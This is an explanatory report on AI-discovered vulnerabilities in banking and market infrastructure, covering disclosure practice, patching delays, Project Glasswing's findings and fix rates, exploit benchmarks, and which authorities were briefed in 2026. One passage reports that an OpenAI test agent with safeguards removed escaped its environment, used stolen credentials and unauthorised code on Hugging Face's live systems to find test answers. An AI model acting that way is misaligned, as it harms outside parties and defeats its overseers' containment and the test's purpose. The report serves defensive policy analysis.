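# Handling AI-found vulnerabilities in systemically important financial infrastructure

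## What counts as systemically important, and how are software flaws normally disclosed?

Banks, payment systems and clearing houses run on software, and large programs contain mistakes. Some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to steal money or data, or to stop a service. The custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. This custom is harder to follow in finance, because an outage at a large bank or clearing house can hurt firms that never ran the faulty software. In 2026, frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models of their time, began finding serious vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them.

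### Which firms and systems carry the label

A systemically important institution is a bank or other financial firm whose failure or outage could damage the whole financial system. No single authority keeps a complete list of them.

The best-known list covers banks. Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, names the global systemically important banks. It uses a method from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank supervisors agree common standards. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the method scores each bank on thirteen indicators, which cover its size, its ties to other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business. The score places the bank in one of five buckets, and banks in higher buckets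 must hold more capital against losses. The 2026 list, published on 25 November, has 29 banks, the same number as the year before, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, with five banks in bucket 3, seven in bucket 2, sixteen in bucket 1 and none in bucket 5.

None of the thirteen indicators measures what software a bank runs. A bank's bucket is therefore a fair guide to how much damage its collapse would do, but not to how easily someone could break into its systems.

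Financial market infrastructure, meaning the shared systems for paying, clearing, settling or recording financial transactions, has its own lists. (Clearing is working out, and often guaranteeing, what each side of a trade owes; settlement is the final exchange of money and securities.) In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury Secretary, can designate such a system if its disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems and so threaten the country's financial stability. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary, and there have been eight designated systems since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. Mondo Visione's *Readout* (2026) reports that there were still eight when the council met on 6 May 2026 and heard about a periodic review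 of these systems. The Federal Reserve lists the lead supervisor for each.

| System | What it does | Lead US supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing House Interbank Payments System (CHIPS) | Large dollar payments | Federal Reserve Board |
| CLS Bank | Settles both sides of a currency trade together | Federal Reserve Board |
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | Clears futures, options and swaps | Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
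| ICE Clear Credit | Clears credit default swaps | Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| Depository Trust Company | Holds and settles shares and bonds | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Fixed Income Clearing Corporation | Clears US government and mortgage-backed debt | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| National Securities Clearing Corporation | Clears shares, corporate and municipal bonds and funds | Securities and Exchange Commission |
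| Options Clearing Corporation | Clears options and futures | Securities and Exchange Commission |

The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation owns three of the eight systems: the Depository Trust Company, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation and the National Securities Clearing Corporation. One corporate group therefore handles much of what happens after a US securities trade.

In Britain, the finance ministry formally recognises payment systems as systemic, and the Bank of England has supervised them since 2009, according to HM Treasury's *Recognised Payment Systems and Digital Settlement Asset Service Providers Fee Regime Consultation*. The Bank also supervises central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller so that neither has to rely on the other, and central securities depositories, which transfer securities after a trade. It puts securities settlement at over £1 trillion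 a day and payments through the systems it supervises at over £400 billion a day. In the euro area, European Central Bank (ECB) rules cover both private systems and those run by central banks. The ECB's *Systemically important payment systems (SIPS)* lists T2, the central banks' own system for large payments, alongside private systems such as EURO1 and Mastercard's clearing system.

Newer lists name critical third parties, which are outside providers, such as cloud or software companies, on which many financial firms depend. One disruption at such a provider could reach many firms or markets at the same time, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The FCA shares oversight with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority. The Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google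 Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle first, in July 2026. By 17 November it had added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The regulators oversee only the services on which finance depends, and banks remain responsible for the risks their suppliers bring. The EU's equivalent list, under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers 19 technology firms, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

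These lists cover only companies. Much of the software inside a bank is open source, meaning code that anyone may use and that volunteers often maintain, with no firm behind it for a ministry to designate. The same EU act makes most financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers. But the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, says in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that these registers may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open source components. An authority can therefore have accurate lists of important banks and suppliers and still not know which of them run a given piece of faulty code.

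### Supervisors, central banks and cyber agencies

A supervisor oversees the safety of individual financial firms. It sets expectations for a firm's controls, inspects them, and can press or order the firm to fix weaknesses. Agencies often split this work. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, and the FCA oversees their conduct.

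Central banks settle payments between banks, can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash, and in many countries oversee the payment systems. Some also operate those systems, as the euro area's central banks do with T2, so a central bank may both own a vulnerable system and be the authority that others turn to when something goes wrong.

Cyber agencies serve every industry, including finance. The main ones are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the United States, the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain and, at EU level, the cybersecurity agency ENISA. They publish warnings and advice, and the national agencies can act as a go-between when a finder cannot reach a software maker. The US agency also keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Cyber agencies generally know more about software than financial supervisors do, but less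 about individual banks. Neither is automatically the first to hear of a new flaw.

### What the technical words mean

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm, and developing one is a separate step from finding the vulnerability. The ESRB notes that when a vulnerability becomes public, it often comes with only a theoretical attack or a demonstration that one is possible. Turning that into an exploit that works against a particular bank has traditionally taken skilled people a good deal of time.

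A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Strictly, it stops being a zero-day once the maker learns of it, but many people keep using the term until a patch exists. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. The finder is whoever discovers the vulnerability, which could be an independent researcher, a bank's own security team, an AI company or its model.

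### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Practice varies between finders, but the usual order runs as follows.

1. The finder discovers the weakness and checks that it is real, preferably on a private copy of the software and not on anybody's live system.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maker, with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the problem. The clock normally starts here.
3. The maker validates the report. Its engineers reproduce the fault, work out which versions have it and judge how severe it is. Some reports end at this point, because the fault is harmless or someone else has already reported it. A confirmed one usually gets a public identifier, a CVE number, so that everybody can refer to the same flaw by the same name.
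4. The maker writes and tests a patch. If other products contain the same code, their makers need to hear as well. Everyone involved keeps quiet during the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy.
5. The maker releases the patch, usually with a short notice of which products need it and how urgently, and users install it.
6. The finder or the maker publishes the technical details, so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake and defenders can check whether anyone used the flaw earlier. Some finders do this on the day of the patch, while others leave users a few weeks.

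The private stage customarily lasts up to 90 days. The ESRB describes this window as standard but not mandatory, often as long as 90 days for more severe vulnerabilities, and open to other arrangements if the two sides agree. A finder who keeps to the limit publishes when it expires, even if there is no patch. Users then face a publicly known flaw with no remedy. The argument for publishing anyway is that a maker with no deadline has little reason to hurry, and that a secret, unfixed flaw also endangers users without their knowledge.

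The 90 days cover the maker's work. Most users learn of the vulnerability only when the patch comes out, so a bank's own work begins at step 5. In an invented example, a finder reports a flaw on day 0, the maker releases a patch on day 80, and the finder publishes the details on day 90. A bank that needs 45 days to install the patch finishes on day 125, so it runs the vulnerable version for 35 days after the details become public.

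For years, defenders were protected during much of that gap because attackers worked slowly. A patch helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals which part the maker changed. Working back from that change to an exploit used to take long enough to leave defenders a margin of weeks. According to the ESRB, frontier AI models can reportedly do it in well under a day, which is why people now argue over whether 90 days still makes sense.

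### One bank's code, shared code, and code under attack

If a flaw is in a program that a bank wrote for its own use, such as part of its online banking service, the bank is both the maker and the only user. Nobody outside the bank has a patch to install, so publishing the details protects hardly anyone, and the bank and the finder may reasonably agree never to publish them in full. The bank can also fix the flaw quickly, since it does not have to wait for another firm. The remaining questions are whether the finder has a safe way to reach the right people in the bank and whether the bank tells its supervisor.

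Software that many banks share poses a different problem. The flaw may be in an operating system, a database or a small open source library deep inside other products, so the bank cannot write the patch and may not know that it uses the component. Because financial firms tend to run the same or very similar technology, the ESRB argues, a vulnerability in a widely used product could lead to a cluster of successful attacks across the sector. Its note distinguishes systematic risk, where many institutions suffer separate attacks, from systemic risk, where attacks together impair the financial system's ability to function. Telling more banks about a flaw early gives them more time to prepare but also increases the risk of a leak.

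Disclosure works differently when an attacker is already exploiting a flaw, whether it is in one bank's code or in software that everyone uses. An embargo is meant to keep attackers from learning about a flaw, so once one of them knows, secrecy mostly hurts defenders. Software makers and cyber agencies therefore tend to issue a warning at once, with a temporary workaround if no patch exists, and withhold only the details that would help other attackers exploit the flaw. A patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who has already used it, so the bank has to search its systems as well as update them, and it may have an incident to report.

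A flaw's category can change quickly. A shared vulnerability under embargo becomes one under active attack as soon as someone else finds and exploits it, and a flaw that seems specific to one bank may turn out to come from a third-party library. The finder may then have to abandon a disclosure plan within hours.

### Why a bank often cannot patch at once

A bank can wait weeks, mostly for good reasons, to install a patch that takes a few minutes and a restart on a home computer.

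A bank's systems are connected to one another, so an update that worked in the vendor's tests may break a connection the vendor didn't know about. Staff therefore test updates first on copies of the bank's own systems. The usual example of the risk is from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

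The next step is change control, the procedure by which a bank approves any change to an important system. The bank needs a written request, a risk assessment, a second person's approval and a plan for undoing the change if it fails. Regulation requires structured processes of this kind. The ESRB accepts that they keep systems stable but says they may also slow down defence. A supervisor who wants faster patching is therefore asking the bank to speed up steps that supervisors have insisted on.

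Uptime requirements narrow the choice further. Many patches need a restart, and a payment system or clearing house cannot simply close for an afternoon, since its users often have no substitute. Operators therefore install these patches during scheduled breaks, often at weekends. Many firms also freeze all but urgent changes around the year-end.

Old systems can be harder to fix because there may be no patch to install. Banks still depend on programs that their makers no longer support or that were written before security was much of a concern. A bank can limit who and what connects to such a system and monitor it closely, but the vulnerability remains. When the software belongs to a supplier, the bank has to wait for the supplier to fix it, and the supplier may be waiting for the volunteers who maintain an open source component.

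These practices assume that flaws are handled one at a time. Banks normally rank vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood of exploitation and potential damage, then fix the top of the list quickly and leave the rest for later. This requires a separate judgement for each vulnerability on each affected system. It worked well enough while serious discoveries were fairly rare and took specialists a long time. The ESRB warns that many severe vulnerabilities arriving at once would force banks to choose between patching fast at the risk of an outage and testing properly while known holes stay open. Ignoring the lesser flaws is also unsafe, because an attacker can sometimes combine several of them into a serious one. Smaller institutions are under the most strain, because much of the cost of defence is the same whatever the size of the bank.

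## What have AI models found in the software banks run on, and how much of it has been fixed?

Most of the public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2026 it opened Project Glasswing, a restricted programme that lets chosen partner organisations use its Mythos models to find and fix vulnerabilities in their software. Anthropic's staff also ran the models on open source code. Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's public count of the open source findings, but for the partners' findings they have only the totals that Anthropic collects and publishes.

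### What the partners found

On 22 May, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Most of the roughly 50 partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

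*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That extrapolation is shaky because it assumes that partners who didn't reply found about as much as those who did, and the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

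The 129,000 is also more than the 93,450 flaws with CVE numbers that the whole software industry had published in 2026 by early November. The lower figure comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities. Both numbers can be right, because a company that repairs its own service often has no reason to publish the flaw. That also means nobody outside the programme can check the larger number.

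These discoveries affect banks mainly by increasing the number of patches they receive. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing. In an independent analysis, the research group Epoch AI found a spike in severe published flaws from 21 large software makers and projects, including Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Red Hat and Linux. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, but perhaps not all.

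### How many findings survived a second look

An AI model can report a flaw that isn't there, so a count of its findings isn't very informative until somebody has checked them. By May, Anthropic's models had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open source projects, and Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

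The latest figures on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard are dated 2 November, when the number of candidate vulnerabilities had grown to 37,966. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed).

That percentage can include flaws that somebody has already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts both as confirmed. It therefore measures how often the model identifies a real fault, which may still be of no use to the people who receive the report. The firms also did not review a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most severe. The roughly 31,000 findings that the firms have not reviewed could easily have a lower confirmation rate.

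Some of the flaws Anthropic reports appear not to be vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting a verdict. This is only one project, but it matters because Anthropic has begun sending findings directly to maintainers, without an outside firm's check. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported to maintainers had gone this way. Some maintainers had asked for this, but it moves the checking from paid firms to people who are often volunteers.

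Claude also tends to rate vulnerabilities as more severe than the software's maintainers do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger. A bank that ordered its repairs by Claude's ratings would find nearly everything marked urgent, so the ratings would do little to help it decide what to fix first.

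### How much has been fixed

The table below compares the open source counts over time. The May row uses dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The shares are calculated from the counts.

| Date | Candidates found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | Share of reported flaws still unpatched |
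|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 94% |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 88% |

Anthropic also said in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported, leaving 86% open.

As of November, maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of all the candidate flaws the models had found, but Anthropic had not yet reported most of these to them. The 88% figure is therefore a better guide to how maintainers are coping, though it includes some reports that will never lead to a patch because the flaw was not real.

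In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the customary 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing the flaws were already overloaded. Later figures show that the first reason explains only a small part of the backlog. By 20 August, the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by 22 May. In early September, Garrity noted, the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all of those were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about three quarters of that group still had no known patch. The true proportion without a patch may be slightly lower, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals.

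Overload explains more of the delay. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic had a backlog too. By 8 October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, Poireault reports. Such delays waste work, and Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. In one case, VulnCheck notes, a company called AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. In August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open source security, partly to pay for patching, according to TNW (2026).

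VulnCheck gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, or about 0.6% of all candidates. It counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, which is separate from the dashboard and lists each finding on its own line. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and concluded that part of it holds and part rests on a misreading. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, so the ledger may lag behind the patches. But VulnCheck is right to complain that Anthropic has not made the ledger and the dashboard easy to reconcile.

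Owners who repair their own code move much faster than volunteers. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within one browser release. Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 and a new scanning tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributed the difference in speed to who owns the code. A bank might patch programs it wrote itself as quickly, but it would still have to test each change. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new weaknesses.

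Anthropic's figure of 629 counts fixes that maintainers have released, and the company says this does not mean users have widely installed them. The dashboard cannot show how many of those fixes the world's large banks have installed.

### What is public about banks' own systems

The CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard include vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system, OpenSSL, the nginx web server and the PostgreSQL database, the kind of software that online services, including banks' services, run on. None of the records is for a program that keeps customer accounts, routes payments or clears trades.

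This is only weakly reassuring. Anthropic scans open source code, while most specialist banking software is private, so its scans would rarely cover it. Banks also have little reason to publish flaws in programs that only they use. Cornelißen makes the same point about Glasswing's technology partners, whose unannounced fixes to their own products never appear on the dashboard.

Anthropic's May update mentions banks twice, and neither case concerns a weakness in a bank's own software. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. The other case was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to customers. The maintainers have since patched it.

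The best public sign of the workload inside a large bank comes from Bank of America, which added 1,000 outside contractors to 3,000 existing staff to work through patches and other fixes for vulnerabilities found by Mythos and other AI models, according to Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. The cost is less clear. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the last quarter, but this also covered work on its controls against money laundering after a near-record fine. *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the cost at more than a hundred million dollars.

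The bank's use of contractors is solid evidence that the repair work is large and still needs people. It doesn't show how many flaws the bank had, how serious they were, or whether they were in its own code or its suppliers'. Few banks could expand a team of that size by a third in a few months, but smaller banks that depend on the same suppliers will have to install many of the same patches.

### From finding a flaw to using it

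A flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it, and models got better at finding flaws before they got better at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open source libraries before its release in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). It was much worse at exploiting them.

ExploitGym, a 2026 benchmark, measures whether AI agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Each of its 898 tasks is built from a real vulnerability. The agent receives evidence that the flaw exists and must produce an exploit with a concrete effect, such as running unauthorized code or reading protected data. *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5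 on 120 (13%). The older GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, Claude Opus 4.6 on 15, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12.

Anthropic's best score on ExploitGym rose roughly tenfold within about two months. The test starts with an agent that already knows of a flaw, which puts it in much the same position as an attacker on the day a patch comes out. The result therefore bears on the period in which a bank is still testing and scheduling an update. Mythos Preview still failed on 83% of the tasks, so in spring 2026 it could not yet reliably turn a published flaw into a break-in. But an attacker does not need every flaw to work, and a large bank may have hundreds open at once.

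### Tests on whole networks

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, first tests frontier models on short puzzles in which they must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. On its expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Each puzzle tests one skill at a time, so these results don't show whether a model can chain together the many steps of a real attack.

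The institute builds cyber ranges to test models. These are simulated networks with realistic weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords. One simulates a company's office network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 14 to 20 hours. Another simulates a power plant's control system. Mythos Preview finished the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, finished the first in three of ten and never finished the second. The institute concluded that the models could attack small, weakly defended networks on their own once they had access to them.

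By December 2026 that description was out of date. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reported that both newer OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, had never succeeded.

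The tests still leave out much of what protects a bank. The spring ranges had no active defenders, no realistic intrusion detection, and no strong penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. They also had fewer machines, users and files than a real company. The December test had no active defenders either. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. A large bank employs people to watch its network around the clock and can cut off a suspicious account during an attack, and none of these results measures how well a model would do against such defences.

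An accident in July offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI was running an internal test based on ExploitGym, with the agent's safeguards removed and plenty of computing power. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the agent exploited a zero-day in an internal service, reached the internet and looked for the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's live systems. The public could not have done the same with the models then on sale, because OpenAI had relaxed the usual limits. But Hugging Face was a real company with real defences, and it detected the intrusion. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

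### How large is the change?

One sceptical argument is that most attackers don't need a frontier model, because weak logins and old, unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. The available figures mostly support this. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 study, in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route, and by abusing stolen credentials in 13%. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cyber agency classed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

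The sceptics are right about where breaches come from, but it is less clear that this should reassure a bank. If known, unpatched flaws are the most common way in, then a tool that turns them into exploits more quickly, combined with a flood of new patches, makes that problem worse. Banks should patch faster and tighten their logins, which they needed to do anyway.

Looking at what has happened since April, VulnCheck traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The open source programme's public output has therefore been small compared with the industry's normal output. The low exploitation rate is weaker evidence that the vulnerabilities pose little danger, because successful coordinated disclosure would also keep exploitation low. The count also excludes private repairs by Glasswing's partners.

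Critics also accuse AI companies of dramatising the risk, which is good publicity for their products. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote in June that Glasswing had been a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Crisanto and colleagues also report that Anthropic used "risk" 336 times in its 2026 statements and OpenAI 30 times. The word count is poor evidence of exaggeration, since a company that publishes more about safety will use the word more often anyway. Schneier's objection about missing details is much stronger, and it still applies to the 129,000.

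Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, takes a position between the two camps. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The other evidence fits this fairly well. Opus 4.6 was already finding serious flaws in February, so Schneier may be right that Mythos was not uniquely good at discovery, and ExploitGym shows the sharp improvement in exploitation. The December results suggest that progress in attacking has not slowed since.

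Crisanto and colleagues found that some large banks see frontier AI as a possible threat to the whole financial system, while others think their existing risk management can handle it. Both groups accept that defences have to get faster.

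## Who was told first in 2026, and who had to wait?

Faster defence depends on knowing what to fix, and in the spring of 2026 some institutions could learn much more about that than others. A few dozen could run Mythos on their own code. Some others could hope that one of those few would tell them about a flaw in software they shared. Most banks and financial authorities heard only that such a model existed and that they should prepare. That warning may help a security chief win a bigger budget, but the bank still doesn't know what to patch.

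| Date in 2026 | Event | What people outside Anthropic received |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Anthropic briefs senior US officials and some industry figures | An account of what the model can do |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing opens | Use of the model, for about 50 organisations |
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet heads of large banks | A general warning |
| Mid-April | UK authorities and large firms hold talks; Financial Stability Board members discuss Mythos in Washington | Shared assessments of the risk |
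| 29 April | Canada's supervisor emails banks and insurers | A warning and advice on good practice |
| Mid-May | Anthropic lets partners share findings outside the programme | Specific flaws, if a partner chooses to pass them on |
| 18 May | Press reports a planned briefing of the Financial Stability Board | Probably an account of what the model can do |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners | Use of the model, after security checks |
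| 12 June | US export control directive | Everyone loses Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | More than 100 US organisations may use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | Access returns from 1 July |

### April: the model for one named bank, a warning for the others

Anthropic told the US government about Mythos Preview before releasing it, according to *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, a Reuters report published by RTÉ. On 7 April, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing with eleven named launch partners. Nine are technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services. The other two are the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, and JPMorgan Chase, the only bank. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software,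 and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

On the same day, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the then chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) broke the news three days later. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which already had the model, could not. Every bank on the guest list was systemically important, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. The officials wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions. None of the reports mentions a specific vulnerability. At least one of the banks, Goldman, was testing Mythos by early June.

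British authorities worked through the existing Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Its members include the Bank of England, the FCA, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre, eight of the biggest banks, four infrastructure providers and two insurers, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic's Mythos*. The regulators planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges later in April. Anthropic's regional head said UK financial institutions would have Mythos itself within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

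It is unclear whether that happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* mentions only a briefing for UK banks, though it says Japan's largest banks had received Mythos by mid-May. By then the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely for now, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. So the group with access was small partly because the US government wanted it to be.

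Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Members of the FSB discussed it there on 15 April, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to it. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's committee on risks, promised to share whatever information was available. He also said that there was no immediate attack or crisis.

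Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, wrote to its firms on 29 April, three weeks after the Treasury meeting. Its email went to the heads of technology, information security and risk at banks and insurers across the country, and it named Mythos as a model that shortens the time available to reduce a risk. The public learned of the email only in July, after Reuters requested it under Canada's access-to-information law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). Officials blacked out parts of it, and the legible part describes sound practices but no particular flaw. Even so, the email reached the people who schedule patches, at far more firms than the Washington meeting did.

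For about the first six weeks, a nondisclosure agreement kept Glasswing findings inside the programme, which widened the gap between insiders and outsiders. Anthropic then told partners they could share the findings with regulators, other firms, open source maintainers and the public, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. News of the change came out on 18 May, the same day Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, published a letter asking for it. He wanted large organisations with access to be free to warn smaller ones that ran the same systems, and he urged OpenAI to make the same change.

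The new terms allowed partners to share information but did not require them to. JPMorgan could now tell a community bank about a flaw in a supplier's product, but nobody has published figures on how often partners have passed on such warnings.

### What the Financial Stability Board was told

On 18 May the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the meeting. He had said at Columbia University in April that Anthropic might have found a way "to crack the whole cyber risk world open".

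The reports describe the planned briefing in two ways. Palyekar, in *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, a Reuters summary, refers first to vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified in the global financial system, and then to a discussion of the model's capabilities. The difference matters because a list of unfixed vulnerabilities in banks' systems would be highly sensitive, whereas Anthropic could describe the model's capabilities to almost any audience.

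The evidence suggests a briefing on capabilities rather than on specific unpatched flaws. FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* reports that Bailey asked for a briefing of this kind, and notes that the FSB's members include China. Less than four weeks later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, citing among other things the risk that China's military intelligence might benefit. Anthropic would have had little reason to show unpatched flaws to a group that includes China, particularly as the FSB coordinates policy and does not repair software. The company may not even have had a list of such flaws, since its partners hold the details of what they find in their own systems.

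The FSB's publications since then are equally general. The Financial Stability Board (2026) reported after its plenary meeting on 1 June that powerful models might sharply increase cyber risks, and that rushed or badly executed patching might add to the problems. The press release did not mention Anthropic, but it would have left out confidential flaws in any case, so the omission proves little. Bailey (2026) wrote in August, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey also asked firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once.

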